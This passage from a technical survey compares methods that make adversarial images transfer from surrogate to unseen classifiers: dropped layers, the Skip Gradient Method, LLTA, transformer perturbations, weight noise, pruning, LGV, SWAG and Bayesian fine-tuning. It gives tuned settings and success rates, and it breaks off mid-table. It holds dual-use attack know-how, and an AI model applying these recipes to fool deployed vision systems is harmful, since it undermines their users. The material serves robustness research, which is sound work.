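| Added to the baseline attack | YOLO v5 (the surrogate) | Average of seven targets |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.39 | 48.25 |
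| Random changes to the images | 18.47 | 42.42 |
| ShakeDrop | 12.54 | 39.40 |
| Random holes in the patch | 6.80 | 32.54 |
| All three | 1.37 | 19.59 |

ShakeDrop on its own lowers the targets' average score by 8.9 points, more than varying the images but less than cutting holes in the patch. These gains may be overstated. The row with nothing added should describe an improved baseline, but its figures are the same as those the paper reports elsewhere for AdvPatch, the older attack that the baseline improves on. If the row shows AdvPatch, each gain also includes the effect of the baseline's improvements. On another surrogate, YOLO v2, those improvements alone lowered the targets' average from 36.46 to 16.59. The ranking of the three additions is therefore more reliable than the size of their effects.

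This experiment tests ShakeDrop both alone and in combination, but it provides little evidence about plain stochastic depth. Huang, Sun and colleagues tested stochastic depth alone as a way to train networks, and Veit and colleagues removed blocks to measure accuracy, but neither group made adversarial examples.

### Weakening every block by the same factor

Attackers can also favour short paths without any randomness. In *Skip Connections Matter*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested this in a pilot with ResNet-18 as the surrogate and VGG-19 as the target. The ordinary I-FGSM attack transferred 52.52% of the time. When they computed the gradient through the skip connections of the last two blocks and ignored those blocks' layers, the rate rose to 62.10%.

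Their Skip Gradient Method applies a milder version of this to every block. The forward pass stays as it was, so the network's predictions do not change. On the backward pass, the attacker multiplies the gradient through each block's layers by a fixed factor γ between 0 and 1:

$$\nabla_x J = \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_L}\,\prod_{l=0}^{L-1}\left(1 + \gamma\,\frac{\partial F(x_l, W_l)}{\partial x_l}\right)\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial x}$$

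Expanding the product gives one term per path, and the term for a path through k blocks has a factor of γᵏ. At γ = 0.2, the value Wu and colleagues use for ResNets, a path through one block keeps a fifth of its usual weight, and a path through three blocks keeps less than 1%.

The method uses the same γ at every step, so it attacks one altered surrogate rather than an ensemble. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate and a budget of 16, it still raised the transfer rate of PGD, a close relative of I-FGSM, from 45.0% to 79.9% on VGG-19 and from 26.6% to 57.2% on Inception-v3. Momentum alone reached 65.4% and 50.2%. Wu and colleagues suggest that skip connections expose low-level information that different networks share.

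The attacker has to choose γ, and the best value depends on the surrogate. It is about 0.2 for ResNets and 0.5 for DenseNets, in which skip connections link each layer to many later ones. The best value depends much less on the target, so an attacker can tune γ by testing transfer to any other network they have.

Changing the balance between paths can raise the transfer rate by 30 points without any variety among the copies, so a random method that also weakens blocks may owe part of its success to the weakening rather than to the virtual ensemble.

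### Random factors around a tuned setting

Fang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Learn Transferable Attack*, turn the Skip Gradient Method into an ensemble. Their attack, LLTA, gives each residual layer its own factor and varies the factors at random. Like the Skip Gradient Method, it changes only the backward pass. At each step it does the following:

1. Set every factor to 0.5, then tune the factors to make the gradient at the current image small. Fang and colleagues argue that a small gradient makes the network behave more linearly, which should help transfer.
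2. Make 30 variants by adding a different random number between −0.5 and 0.5 to each tuned factor, and pair each variant with a randomly resized and padded copy of the image.
3. Use some of the variants to compute a trial change to the image, and use the others to compute a further gradient from the changed image. Repeat this five times.
4. Update the image using the average of both sets of gradients.

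The alternation in step 3 is a form of meta-learning, which rewards changes that still work on variants not used to make them. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, Fang and colleagues measured the average transfer rate to 11 ordinarily trained networks. All four versions below include the varied images and the meta-learning:

| Factors on the backward pass | Transfer rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 57.95 |
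| Tuned, no random variation | 71.07 |
| Random variation around 0.5, no tuning | 80.38 |
| Random variation around the tuned values | 86.67 |

Having many variants matters more here than having one good setting, since random variation adds 15.6 points to a tuned network, compared with the 6.3 points that tuning adds to a randomly varied one.

However, LLTA's tuned factors make a fairly poor single surrogate. In the same paper, the Skip Gradient Method reaches 79.46% when combined with similar random resizing of the image. That is 8 points better than tuned LLTA without random variation, and almost as good as LLTA with random variation but no tuning. LLTA's full attack beats this stronger single surrogate by 7.2 points, but computes more than 50 gradients per step instead of one. Many random variants still seem to help, but probably by less than 15.6 points.

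Fang and colleagues also tried fewer factors. A single factor for the whole network gave 83.39%, and four factors gave 84.83%, so most of the benefit doesn't depend on varying each layer separately.

### Shorter classifiers inside a vision transformer

Vision transformers have other components that can be dropped or weakened. They divide an image into patches and represent each patch as a vector, called a token. An extra class token gathers information from the others, and the final classifier uses only the class token. Each block has an attention part, whose parallel "heads" compute how much each token should draw on the others, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Both parts have skip connections.

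*On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers* (Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues, 2021) applies the final classifier to the class token after every block. The 2026 benchmark lists this method as SETR. Reading the class token after block k amounts to removing all later blocks, so a transformer with 12 blocks provides 12 classifiers of increasing depth, compared with the 4,096 subnetworks of stochastic depth. The attack raises the loss of all 12 together. It needs little extra computation because the full network already produces all the intermediate class tokens.

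Their surrogates were three sizes of DeiT, a family of vision transformers. Up to the sixth block, the classifiers' accuracy on ImageNet was close to zero, because training had fitted the final classifier only to the last class token. Naseer and colleagues therefore added a small module after each block and trained them for one pass through ImageNet, with the original weights frozen. The table shows transfer rates to ResNet-152, in percent, with MI-FGSM and a budget of 16.

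| Surrogate | Weights (millions) | Last classifier only | All classifiers | All classifiers, with trained modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-T | 5 | 45.6 | 45.6 | 54.0 |
| DeiT-S | 22 | 45.1 | 49.5 | 61.7 |
| DeiT-B | 86 | 44.7 | 54.3 | 70.2 |

Using the intermediate classifiers without further training helps the largest surrogate by 9.6 points but doesn't help the smallest. The trained modules add more in every case. Since they add no members to the ensemble, most of the gain seems to come from making the existing members more accurate.

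This improvement requires the original training data or similar data. *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2021) criticizes this requirement and notes that many vision transformers have too few class tokens to build such an ensemble. Naseer and colleagues suggest averaging the patch tokens in networks without a class token.

### Random changes inside transformer blocks

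Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Computation Redundancy in ViTs to Boost Adversarial Transferability*, keep all the blocks and perturb what happens inside them. The benchmark appears to list this attack as LL2S. It uses several operations, and a learned policy chooses which to apply to each block. Before combining them, Liu, Wang and colleagues tested each one separately by adding it to MI-FGSM on a ViT. Three of them create random variants:

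- **Masking attention scores.** The attack sets a random share of the scores between tokens to zero. This happens before the softmax, the function that turns scores into weights, so the affected tokens still receive some attention. With up to 40% of the scores masked, the attack still fooled the ViT itself consistently. Transfer first rose and then fell as the share increased, with a peak that depended on the target.
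- **Shuffling heads.** The attack swaps attention patterns between heads at random. More shuffling generally helped, until it affected every head in half the layers.
- **Copying the feed-forward part.** The attack averages several copies of this part, each with its own dropout mask. Transfer improved as the maximum number of copies rose from one to five, and a dropout probability of 0.3 worked best throughout.

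That probability is 50 times the 0.006 that Li and colleagues used for Inception-v3. The transformer can probably tolerate it because the skip connection bypasses the masked part, averaging several copies reduces the noise, and training with dropout has made the network less dependent on individual units. Transfer got worse at a probability of 0.5.

Liu, Wang and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Ren and colleagues that comes closer to stochastic depth, because it drops whole attention blocks during the attack. They describe its findings as consistent with their own, that moderate dropping helps but too much hurts. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use dropout to vary surrogates based on CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. They draw the dropout probabilities from a range that widens as the attack proceeds.

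### Perturbing several real transformers

In *ViT-EnsembleAttack*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2025) start with four separately trained transformers and make three randomly perturbed versions of each. One version drops attention heads, another multiplies attention scores by random factors, and the third mixes the feed-forward output with a shuffled copy of itself. They set the strength of each perturbation by attacking the perturbed network and measuring how well the attack transfers to the other three original models. This requires no queries to the real target, but the attacker needs several models.

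The full attack also rebalances the four networks' losses and takes steps three times as large as usual. Cao and colleagues tested these parts separately. The table shows average success rates, in percent, on two groups of eight targets:

| Version of the attack | Transformers | Mainly convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|
| Four intact networks | 70.5 | 48.1 |
| With perturbed versions | 93.4 | 78.8 |
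| With larger steps | 87.1 | 65.5 |
| With larger steps and perturbed versions | 98.0 | 88.1 |

Larger steps help a great deal even without perturbation, because ten steps were not enough for the ordinary attack, which still failed to fool two of its own surrogates on more than 20% of images. Some of the 30.7-point gain from perturbation on convolutional targets could therefore come from a stronger attack on the surrogates rather than greater variety. When both versions use larger steps, perturbation still adds 22.6 points on those targets.

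Perturbation also increases the computation the attack requires. Each step runs every perturbed version twice, for a total of 24 passes, compared with four for the ordinary ensemble, and the search for suitable strengths adds further computation. Repeating passes on intact networks would not help, however, because each repetition would produce the same gradient.

All three perturbations improved transfer when Cao and colleagues used them separately. Leaving out the feed-forward mixing reduced transfer the most, which they attribute to the other two both acting on attention. Perturbing different parts of a network may therefore provide more useful variety than perturbing the same part in two ways. The experiments always started with four real transformers, so they do not show how much these perturbations would improve transfer from a single one.

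## Does random noise on the weights work without any retraining?

Ghost networks and dropped layers leave the trained weights unchanged. An attacker can also change the weights, most simply by adding a little random noise to all of them. This makes adversarial examples transfer more often if the noise has the right strength. However, it helped less than randomly resizing the image in two experiments that tested both.

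Write w₀ for the trained weights of the base network. At each step t, the attacker draws new noise e_t and attacks the network with weights

$$w_t = w_0 + e_t, \qquad e_t \sim N(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Every weight gets independent noise with the same standard deviation σ. This noise is isotropic, meaning it is equally likely to point in any direction in weight space. After each step, the attacker discards the noise and returns to w₀, so the noise does not build up. Each step still needs only one gradient, as with a sequence of ghost networks.

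With so many weights, the total size of the noise hardly varies between draws and is close to σ√p, where p is the number of weights. ResNet-50 has 25,557,032 weights, so σ = 0.005 gives a distance of about 25. The virtual surrogates are therefore spread almost evenly over a sphere around the base network, and σ sets its radius.

### How the noise reaches the pixels

The attack uses only the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, so the noise matters only through its effect on that gradient. Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2022), in *LGV*, work out this effect to first order. Let g(x, w) be the gradient at image x for a network with weights w. For small noise,

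$$g(x, w_0 + e) \approx g(x, w_0) + M e, \qquad M_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 J}{\partial x_i\,\partial w_j}.$$

The matrix M has a row for each pixel value and a column for each weight. Its entry M_ij measures how much the gradient at pixel value i changes when weight j increases slightly. Since e has mean zero and covariance σ²I, the gradient approximately follows

$$g(x, w_0 + e) \sim N\big(g(x, w_0),\; \sigma^2 M M^{\mathsf T}\big).$$

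Noise added directly to the gradient would have covariance σ²I, so it would be equally strong at every pixel and independent between pixels. Noise on the weights produces gradient noise whose structure comes from M, which depends on the network and the image.

A two-layer network with no activation functions shows where this structure comes from. It computes a score aᵀWx, where each row of W is a pattern that the first layer detects and a determines how much each pattern counts. The gradient of the score with respect to the input x is Wᵀa. Noise e_a on the second layer changes this gradient by Wᵀe_a, a random mixture of the learned patterns. Noise on W changes it without any such structure, because no learned layer lies between W and the pixels. In a deep network, most weights have many layers below them, so most of the noise affects the gradient through learned features.

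The noise at pixel value i has variance σ² Σ_j M_ij², so it is strongest where the gradient depends most on the exact weights. At those pixels, the gradient's sign often flips between steps, so the changes to the pixel values partly cancel. Pixels whose gradient keeps its sign change steadily in one direction. This may be why the noise helps, since the target's weights also differ from the surrogate's.

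The first-order formula cannot explain everything, because the term Me has mean zero. If an attacker averaged the gradients of many noisy networks at the same image, this term would cancel, leaving the ordinary gradient plus higher-order terms that depend on the curvature of the loss with respect to the weights.

### Random directions on ImageNet

Gubri and colleagues tested weight noise with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. They used 2,000 ImageNet images that all eight targets classified correctly, and ran 50 steps of I-FGSM with a budget of 4, a quarter of the usual 16. They repeated the experiment three times, each time with a different trained ResNet-50 and different images. With σ at 0.005 and new noise at every step, they obtained these transfer rates, in percent:

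| Target | Intact surrogate | Weight noise | Ghost networks | Random resizing of the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 45.3 | 60.6 | 63.9 | 75.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 29.6 | 40.5 | 43.8 | 56.4 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 28.8 | 39.9 | 43.3 | 59.6 |
| WideResNet-50 | 31.5 | 44.4 | 47.4 | 61.6 |
| DenseNet-201 | 17.5 | 22.9 | 24.8 | 41.6 |
| VGG-19 | 16.6 | 22.7 | 24.1 | 39.7 |
| Inception-v1 | 10.4 | 13.9 | 14.6 | 27.7 |
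| Inception-v3 | 5.3 | 6.6 | 6.8 | 15.2 |

Weight noise raises the attack's success rate by 15.3 percentage points against another ResNet-50 but by only 1.3 against Inception-v3, and the smaller gain is about as much as the rates varied between runs. Much of this difference arises because the attack succeeded less often against Inception-v3 to begin with. Relative to the rate without noise, the increase is 31% to 41% on the first seven targets and 25% on Inception-v3. When Gubri and colleagues capped the overall length of the change to the image instead of the change to each pixel, the gains were larger but followed a similar pattern. The rate rose from 53.9% to 74.4% on ResNet-50 and from 7.9% to 11.2% on Inception-v3.

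Ghost networks do slightly better than weight noise on all eight targets, even though a ghost of ResNet-50 depends on only 16 random numbers and a noisy copy on more than 25 million. So using more random numbers does not by itself produce better surrogates. The result also doesn't support Gubri and colleagues' suspicion that ghost networks are a poor substitute for exploring the space of weights, at least when exploring means moving in random directions. They may be right about more careful exploration.

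Two further tests help explain the gain. Gubri and colleagues first added noise directly to the gradient, with standard deviations from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻². None of these settings improved transfer to any target, so randomness alone is not enough. They then chose ten random directions in weight space and used one fixed noisy network for the whole attack. Moving further from the base network in any of these directions only reduced transfer, so the attacker has to keep changing the surrogate, as with ghost networks.

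The method needs no retraining, but with ResNet-50 it does need training data. This network contains batch-normalization layers, which rescale activations using averages recorded during training. Adding noise to the weights changes the activations, so the recorded averages no longer fit. Gubri and colleagues measured them again for each noisy network by running 10% of the training images through it. For 50 networks, that amounts to five forward passes through ImageNet, compared with the 130 passes needed to train a ResNet-50, and the attacker can reuse the networks for every image.

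### Larger gains in other experiments

Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Making Substitute Models More Bayesian Can Enhance Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, describe the same noise as a simple posterior, a probability distribution over weights plausible given the training data. They centre it on the trained weights and give it the same variance in every direction, because the attacker does not know where the target's weights lie. Without further training, the data determine only the centre of this distribution, so the attacker has to choose its width.

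The experiment with random noise on the weights used CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 surrogate, a budget of 4 and six targets of other architectures. With σ = 0.012, the best value found, the average transfer rate of I-FGSM rose from 43.06% to 57.36%. The rate rose for every target, with the smallest gain on PyramidNet, from 12.70% to 19.61%, and the largest on ResNeXt, from 57.95% to 75.38%.

Noise also raised the average for FGSM, a single-step attack, from 30.51% to 36.22%. With only one step, the attacker cannot switch networks between steps, so switching cannot be the only source of the benefit.

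On ImageNet, Li, Guo and colleagues found much larger gains than Gubri and colleagues did. With a ResNet-50 as the surrogate, weight noise raised the transfer rate from 39.22% to 66.70% on VGG-19 and from 15.60% to 31.04% on Inception-v3. On ResNet-152, both groups started from just under 30%, but noise raised the rate to 55.62% for Li, Guo and colleagues and only 40.5% for Gubri and colleagues. Li, Guo and colleagues used twice the budget, larger steps and a different trained ResNet-50. Any of these could have contributed to the difference, and neither paper separates their effects. Both groups found a gain on every ImageNet target, but its size is uncertain.

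*Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Bayesian Attacks* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test on ten ImageNet targets, including four vision transformers. I-FGSM on the intact ResNet-50 transferred at an average rate of 20.5%, and weight noise raised this to about 28%. Momentum alone reached 27.1%, and randomly resizing the image reached 44.5%.

Weight noise became much more useful when Li, Guo and colleagues also added random noise to the image before computing each gradient. The two together reached an average of 45.1%, about the same as random resizing, but needed many more gradients because each step combined five draws of the weights with five of the image noise. They then fitted the image noise to the changes the attack had made in earlier steps, which raised the average to 56.4%, still without retraining.

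Noise on the image helps even though noise on the gradient does not. Noise u on the image changes the gradient by approximately Hu, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. Its effect on the attack therefore depends on the network, as the effect of weight noise does.

### Why the strength has to be right

As with other perturbations, too little noise leaves the copies almost identical and too much ruins their accuracy. Gubri and colleagues report that only a narrow range of σ increases transfer.

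In their ResNet-50 measurements, noise at four times the best strength made the network practically useless. At the best strength, σ = 0.005, which is a distance of about 25 from the base network, the combined predictions of 50 noisy networks were correct on 76.17% of test images, compared with 76.14% for the intact network. At a distance of 100, or a σ of about 0.02, the loss on unaltered images had risen by 6.67. For comparison, assigning equal probability to all 1,000 ImageNet classes gives a loss of ln 1000, or about 6.9.

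On CIFAR-10, Li, Guo and colleagues drew 100 noisy networks at σ = 0.009. The least accurate classified 90.59% of test images correctly, compared with 91.68% for the network without noise. The best σ for transfer was a third larger. Weight noise thus seems to become useful while the networks are still almost as accurate as the original, so the 10% rule for ghost networks may not suit it.

The attacker also can't simply copy σ from one network to another. If a layer feeds into batch normalization, doubling all its weights leaves the network's output essentially unchanged, but the same σ then disturbs the output only half as much. The effect of the noise depends on its size relative to the weights and on how sensitive the network is to changes in them. Training can alter this sensitivity even when the architecture stays the same. Gubri and colleagues found that the best σ doubled for a ResNet-50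 they had trained further to reach a flatter region. For ordinary ResNet-50s on ImageNet, the two groups settled on similar values, 0.005 and 0.006, which gives an attacker a reasonable first guess for that architecture.

### Removing weights at random

*RaPA* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) also needs no training. It sets each affected weight to zero with probability p and draws a new selection every time it computes a gradient. The size of each change is therefore proportional to the weight, whereas isotropic noise disturbs large and small weights equally.

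Su and colleagues tested targeted attacks with a budget of 16 and up to 1,000 steps, using five pruned copies of a ResNet-50 at each step. The average success rate over 16 networks, including the surrogate, peaked at 72.4% with p = 0.05. An attack that used only random resizing reached 42.0%. Across values of p from 0.01 to 0.09, the average was 66.3%, so the exact value mattered less than pruning at all. The best value still depended on the surrogate, and they used 0.02 for Inception-v3 and 0.01 for ViT.

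As p increased, the output probabilities of the pruned copies differed more from one another, while their accuracy on ordinary images fell. Transfer rose until p reached 0.05 and then declined, even though the copies kept becoming more different.

The success rate also depends on which weights are pruned. Pruning only the normalization layers gave a success rate of 72.1%, compared with 65.1% for pruning only the convolutional layers. The normalization layers hold about 0.2% of ResNet-50's weights, but each of those weights scales or shifts a whole channel of activations, so removing one has a broad effect. Masking the least important weights, a method listed in Wang and colleagues' benchmark, works less well. In Su and colleagues' tests on six transformer-based targets, it succeeded 20.7% of the time, compared with 45.0% for random pruning.

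Su and colleagues argue that ordinary adversarial examples depend too heavily on a few of the surrogate's weights. To test this, they removed the 0.5% of weights that mattered most to each example. The success rate on the surrogate fell from 98.2% to 16.0% for examples made with random resizing, and from 98.2% to 64.5% for those made with RaPA. Removing the least important 0.5% made almost no difference in either case. The comparison is biased towards RaPA because RaPA optimised its examples on pruned networks, but it still shows that random changes to the weights can make an attack depend less on a few of them.

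## What does a short extra training run add?

Random changes to the weights help an attacker who has only a trained network. An attacker who also has training data can briefly continue training the base network and use the resulting networks as surrogates. This raises transfer rates much more than random noise does, and the simplest version takes less than a tenth of the computation of training a network from scratch.

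### Saving networks along the way

Gubri and colleagues introduced the simplest version, LGV (short for "large geometric vicinity"), in the same paper as their tests of weight noise. It relies on stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training algorithm. At each step, SGD computes the gradient of the loss on a small random batch of training images and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. The learning rate determines how far they move. Ordinary training begins with a high learning rate and lowers it in stages so that the weights settle. LGV raises it again and keeps it high:

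1. Start from the trained weights w₀ of the base network.
2. Run SGD for 10 epochs (passes through the training images) at a constant learning rate of 0.05, half the rate at which the base network's training began.
3. Save a copy of the weights four times per epoch, which gives 40 networks.
4. Shuffle the 40 networks.
5. Run I-FGSM, using the next network in the list at each step and returning to the start of the list when it runs out.

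The attacker does the training once and can then attack any number of images. Each attack step still needs only one gradient.

Gubri and colleagues tested LGV with the same ResNet-50 surrogates, eight targets and budget of 4 as their weight-noise experiment. The table shows transfer rates in percent. The third column gives the best rate from any combination of momentum, ghost networks, random resizing and the Skip Gradient Method. The fourth gives the rate for a single network whose weights are the average of the 40 saved sets.

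| Target | Intact surrogate | Best combination of other methods | Average of the LGV weights | LGV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 45.3 | 81.2 | 84.9 | 95.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 29.6 | 66.9 | 63.9 | 85.5 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 28.8 | 68.7 | 62.1 | 83.7 |
| WideResNet-50 | 31.5 | 70.0 | 61.1 | 82.1 |
| DenseNet-201 | 17.5 | 50.9 | 44.2 | 69.3 |
| VGG-19 | 16.6 | 56.0 | 42.4 | 67.8 |
| Inception-v1 | 10.4 | 42.1 | 31.5 | 58.1 |
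| Inception-v3 | 5.3 | 23.6 | 12.2 | 25.3 |

LGV has the highest success rate on every target. Against another ResNet-50, it gains 50 points over the intact surrogate, compared with 15 for weight noise. Three out of four attacks on Inception-v3 still fail, and LGV's lead there over the best combination is no larger than the variation between runs. Against both Inception networks, the success rate was already falling by the fiftieth attack step, so an example can overfit to 40 related networks, just as it can to one.

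Adding momentum and random resizing to LGV raised the rate to 45.4% on Inception-v3 and 82.3% on DenseNet-201. Adding ghost-network erosion lowered the rate slightly on all eight targets. Gubri and colleagues base their suspicion about ghost networks on this drop, but it may have a simpler cause. They eroded the LGV networks as strongly as Li, Bai and colleagues had eroded intact ResNet-50s, although the LGV networks were less accurate to begin with.

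### How far to move

The high learning rate moves the weights far from where they started. In the first epochs of LGV, the training loss jumps from 0.95 to 3.1, which Gubri and colleagues interpret as SGD leaving the region of low loss that contained the base network. The high learning rate also reduces test accuracy, from 76.14% for the base network to 70.83% for the 40 networks together.

Learning rates between 0.01 and 0.1 all worked well, and the usable range was much wider than for weight noise. Below 0.005 the benefit shrank quickly, probably because the saved networks stayed too similar to the base network. At a learning rate of 1, training became chaotic, and the transfer rate to another ResNet-50 fell from about 95% to 9%.

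Individually, the saved networks are mostly worse surrogates than the base network. When Gubri and colleagues attacked each one alone for all 50 steps, none consistently beat the base network. The same was true of fixed ghost networks.

An attacker who cannot store 40 networks can use the average of their weights instead. Let w̄ be this average, g(x, w) the gradient at image x for weights w, and M the matrix from the previous section that describes how the gradient responds to small changes in the weights. For K saved networks close to w̄,

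$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} g(x, w_k) \approx g(x, \bar w) + M\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(w_k - \bar w) = g(x, \bar w),$$

because the differences from an average add up to zero. To first order, the averaged network therefore has the same gradient as all 40 combined. In practice it does far better than the base network but falls 10 to 27 points short of the full set, so the approximation leaves out much of what the separate networks contribute.

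### Fitting a distribution to the saved weights

*A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Maddox, Garipov and colleagues, 2019) describes a way to generate any number of networks, rather than just forty, from a similar training run. The method, SWAG, was designed to estimate how uncertain a network's predictions are. It also runs SGD at a constant learning rate from a trained network, but it fits a Gaussian distribution to the weights that SGD visits and then draws new networks from that distribution.

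The simpler, diagonal version keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its value and one of its square. After T updates of these averages,

$$\bar w = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} w_i, \qquad \Sigma_{\mathrm{diag}} = \mathrm{diag}\big(\overline{w^2} - \bar w^2\big).$$

Suppose a weight has the values 0.10, 0.12 and 0.14 at three updates. Its mean is 0.12 and its standard deviation is about 0.016, so SWAG draws new values around 0.12 with that spread. It adds hardly any noise to a weight that hardly moved during training, whereas isotropic noise disturbs both weights equally.

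The diagonal version ignores the fact that weights move together. The full version also stores the last K deviations from the running mean as the columns of a matrix D̂, and draws a network by computing

$$\tilde w = \bar w + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\,\Sigma_{\mathrm{diag}}^{1/2}\, z_1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{2(K-1)}}\,\hat D\, z_2.$$

Here z₁ contains one standard normal random number for every weight, and z₂ contains only K such numbers. The term with z₁ changes each weight independently, while the term with z₂ shifts all the weights together in directions that training has already taken. Both terms include the variance of the individual weights, so the factors of √2 halve the variance of each term.

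SWAG takes up much less space than a collection of networks. At four bytes per weight, a copy of ResNet-50 takes up about 102 megabytes. The diagonal version of SWAG needs two such copies, or 204 megabytes, and the full version needs K more copies. LGV's 40 networks take up about 4.1 gigabytes. But Maddox and colleagues re-measure the batch-normalization averages for every network they draw, as Gubri and colleagues did for weight noise. LGV doesn't need this step because training already updates those averages.

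### Training a network to withstand weight noise

LGV and SWAG use the weights that ordinary SGD produces during training. Li, Guo and colleagues instead first train the base network further, in the full version of their attack, so that its noisy copies remain good classifiers. The 2026 benchmark lists this version as MBA ("More Bayesian Attack").

The ideal objective is the average loss over N training images and M random changes to the weights:

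$$\min_{\hat w}\; \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{M} J(x_i, y_i;\, \hat w + \Delta w_j), \qquad \Delta w_j \sim N(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Here ŵ is the centre of the distribution, the only thing that training changes. Each update would need M gradients, so Li, Guo and colleagues replace the average with the worst case among reasonably probable changes. For isotropic noise, these changes fill a ball around ŵ. If λ is the radius of the ball and L(w) is the average loss over the training images, the objective becomes

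$$\min_{\hat w}\; \max_{\lVert \Delta w\rVert_2 \le \lambda}\; L(\hat w + \Delta w).$$

Finding the worst change would normally require a search. For a small change, however, the loss is approximately L(ŵ) + Δwᵀ∇L(ŵ), which rises fastest along the gradient. The worst change therefore has a simple formula:

$$\Delta w^{*} = \lambda\, \frac{\nabla L(\hat w)}{\lVert \nabla L(\hat w)\rVert_2}.$$

After substitution, the objective becomes L(ŵ) + λ‖∇L(ŵ)‖₂. Training therefore lowers the loss and penalises a steep slope at ŵ, which pushes the network towards a flat region.

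The gradient of this objective is ∇L(ŵ) + HΔw*, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. For ResNet-50, H would have more than 25 million rows and as many columns. Fortunately, training needs only the product HΔw*, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights move along Δw*. Li, Guo and colleagues estimate it by moving a small fraction γ of the way and computing the gradient again:

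$$H\Delta w^{*} \approx \frac{1}{\gamma}\Big[\nabla L(\hat w + \gamma\,\Delta w^{*}) - \nabla L(\hat w)\Big].$$

Each update then takes two gradients, however many noisy copies the attacker wants to use later.

The worst case is only a loose substitute for the average. On ImageNet, Li, Guo and colleagues set λ to 1, so training protects the network against weight changes of length 1 in the most harmful direction. The attack uses random changes at least ten times as long, since even the smallest σ they report using in attacks, 0.002, moves ResNet-50's weights a distance of about 10. The derivation doesn't guarantee that protection against the short changes also protects against the longer random ones, so the evidence for the method is experimental.

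Li, Guo and colleagues also run SWAG during this training. At each attack step, they draw new weights from

$$w \sim N\big(\bar w,\; \Sigma_{\mathrm{SWAG}} + \sigma^2 I\big),$$

which combines the variation observed in training with isotropic noise. They use only the diagonal version because the full one made little difference to the success rate. This is a little surprising, since the full version is the one that captures how weights move together.

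### What each part contributes

Li, Guo and colleagues extended their weight-noise experiment on CIFAR-10 by adding the other parts one at a time. The table shows transfer rates in percent, and its last column is for PyramidNet, the most resistant of the six targets.

| Surrogate | FGSM, average | I-FGSM, average | I-FGSM, PyramidNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 30.51 | 43.06 | 12.70 |
| Isotropic noise, no extra training | 36.22 | 57.36 | 19.61 |
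| Isotropic noise, with extra training | 47.00 | 78.98 | 41.50 |
| Isotropic noise and SWAG, with extra training | 50.74 | 83.38 | 48.93 |

For I-FGSM, extra training adds 21.6 points to the result with noise alone, and SWAG adds another 4.4. Extra training also raises the accuracy of the central network by 1 point, to 92.65%, and that of the worst of 100 noisy copies by 1.3 points, to 91.91%. So a better surrogate does not have to be a worse classifier, although it was with LGV on ImageNet.

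The 4.4 points may not all come from SWAG. Li, Guo and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 for training without SWAG and 0.05 with it, which is also LGV's rate on ImageNet. They also changed λ from 2 to 0.2. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of fitting a distribution from that of moving the weights further.

The gains are larger on ImageNet. With a ResNet-50 surrogate and a budget of 8, the full method had an average transfer rate of 91.33% on ten targets with other architectures, compared with 72.28% for LGV and 27.69% for plain I-FGSM. On Inception-v3, isotropic noise alone had a rate of 31.0%. Extra training raised it to 51.0%, and SWAG with the higher learning rate raised it to 73.2%. This last step added only 4.3 points on VGG-19, where the rate was already above 93%.

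In *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Bayesian Attacks*, Li, Guo and colleagues compared the two methods again on ten ImageNet targets, including four vision transformers. They strengthened LGV by using five of its saved networks at each step instead of one. The average success rate was 56.06% for their 2023 method and 45.20% for LGV, which narrowed the lead to about 11 points.

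In the same paper, the average was 47.66% with the worst-case term switched off (λ = 0), only slightly better than LGV, and 55.58% with λ = 1. The term therefore adds about 8 points. Most of the improvement over the intact network's 20.47% comes from ordinary training at a high learning rate combined with sampling.

### The comparison with cSGLD

In their 2020 paper, Gubri, Cordy and colleagues had already used a Bayesian training method, cSGLD, to collect surrogates. It adds random noise to the gradients during training and repeatedly raises and lowers the learning rate, and the attacker saves networks as it runs. This gives a fixed set of networks, whereas Li, Guo and colleagues can draw new ones at every attack step. The two groups' results with a ResNet-50 surrogate and a budget of 4 are as follows, in percent:

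| Target | cSGLD | Fine-tuned Bayesian attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.71 | 97.14 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 65.11 | 77.93 |
| DenseNet | 61.49 | 80.32 |
| MNASNet | 51.81 | 82.15 |
| EfficientNet | 31.11 | 61.15 |

The gaps are large, from 13 to 30 points, but Li, Guo and colleagues copied the cSGLD figures from the earlier paper instead of rerunning the attack. Differences in the base networks, the test images or the number of gradients per step could explain part of the gap. LGV's results show how much such details can matter. With the same budget and number of steps, Gubri and colleagues report 83.7% for LGV on ResNeXt-50, which is higher than the 77.93% here. But when Li, Guo and colleagues ran both methods themselves on the larger ResNeXt-101 with a budget of 8, LGV was 23 points behind.

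### Training for noise on the image as well

The extended method of Li, Guo and colleagues also trains the network to withstand small changes to the images. The derivation is the same. The worst small change to each training image points along the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, so one more gradient per update is enough to account for it. Each attack step uses the same 25 combinations of weights and image noise as the version without extra training.

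The table shows transfer rates on ImageNet, in percent, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 8. The average covers all ten targets. BEiT, like ViT, is a vision transformer.

| Attack | Extra training | Average | VGG-19 | ViT | BEiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
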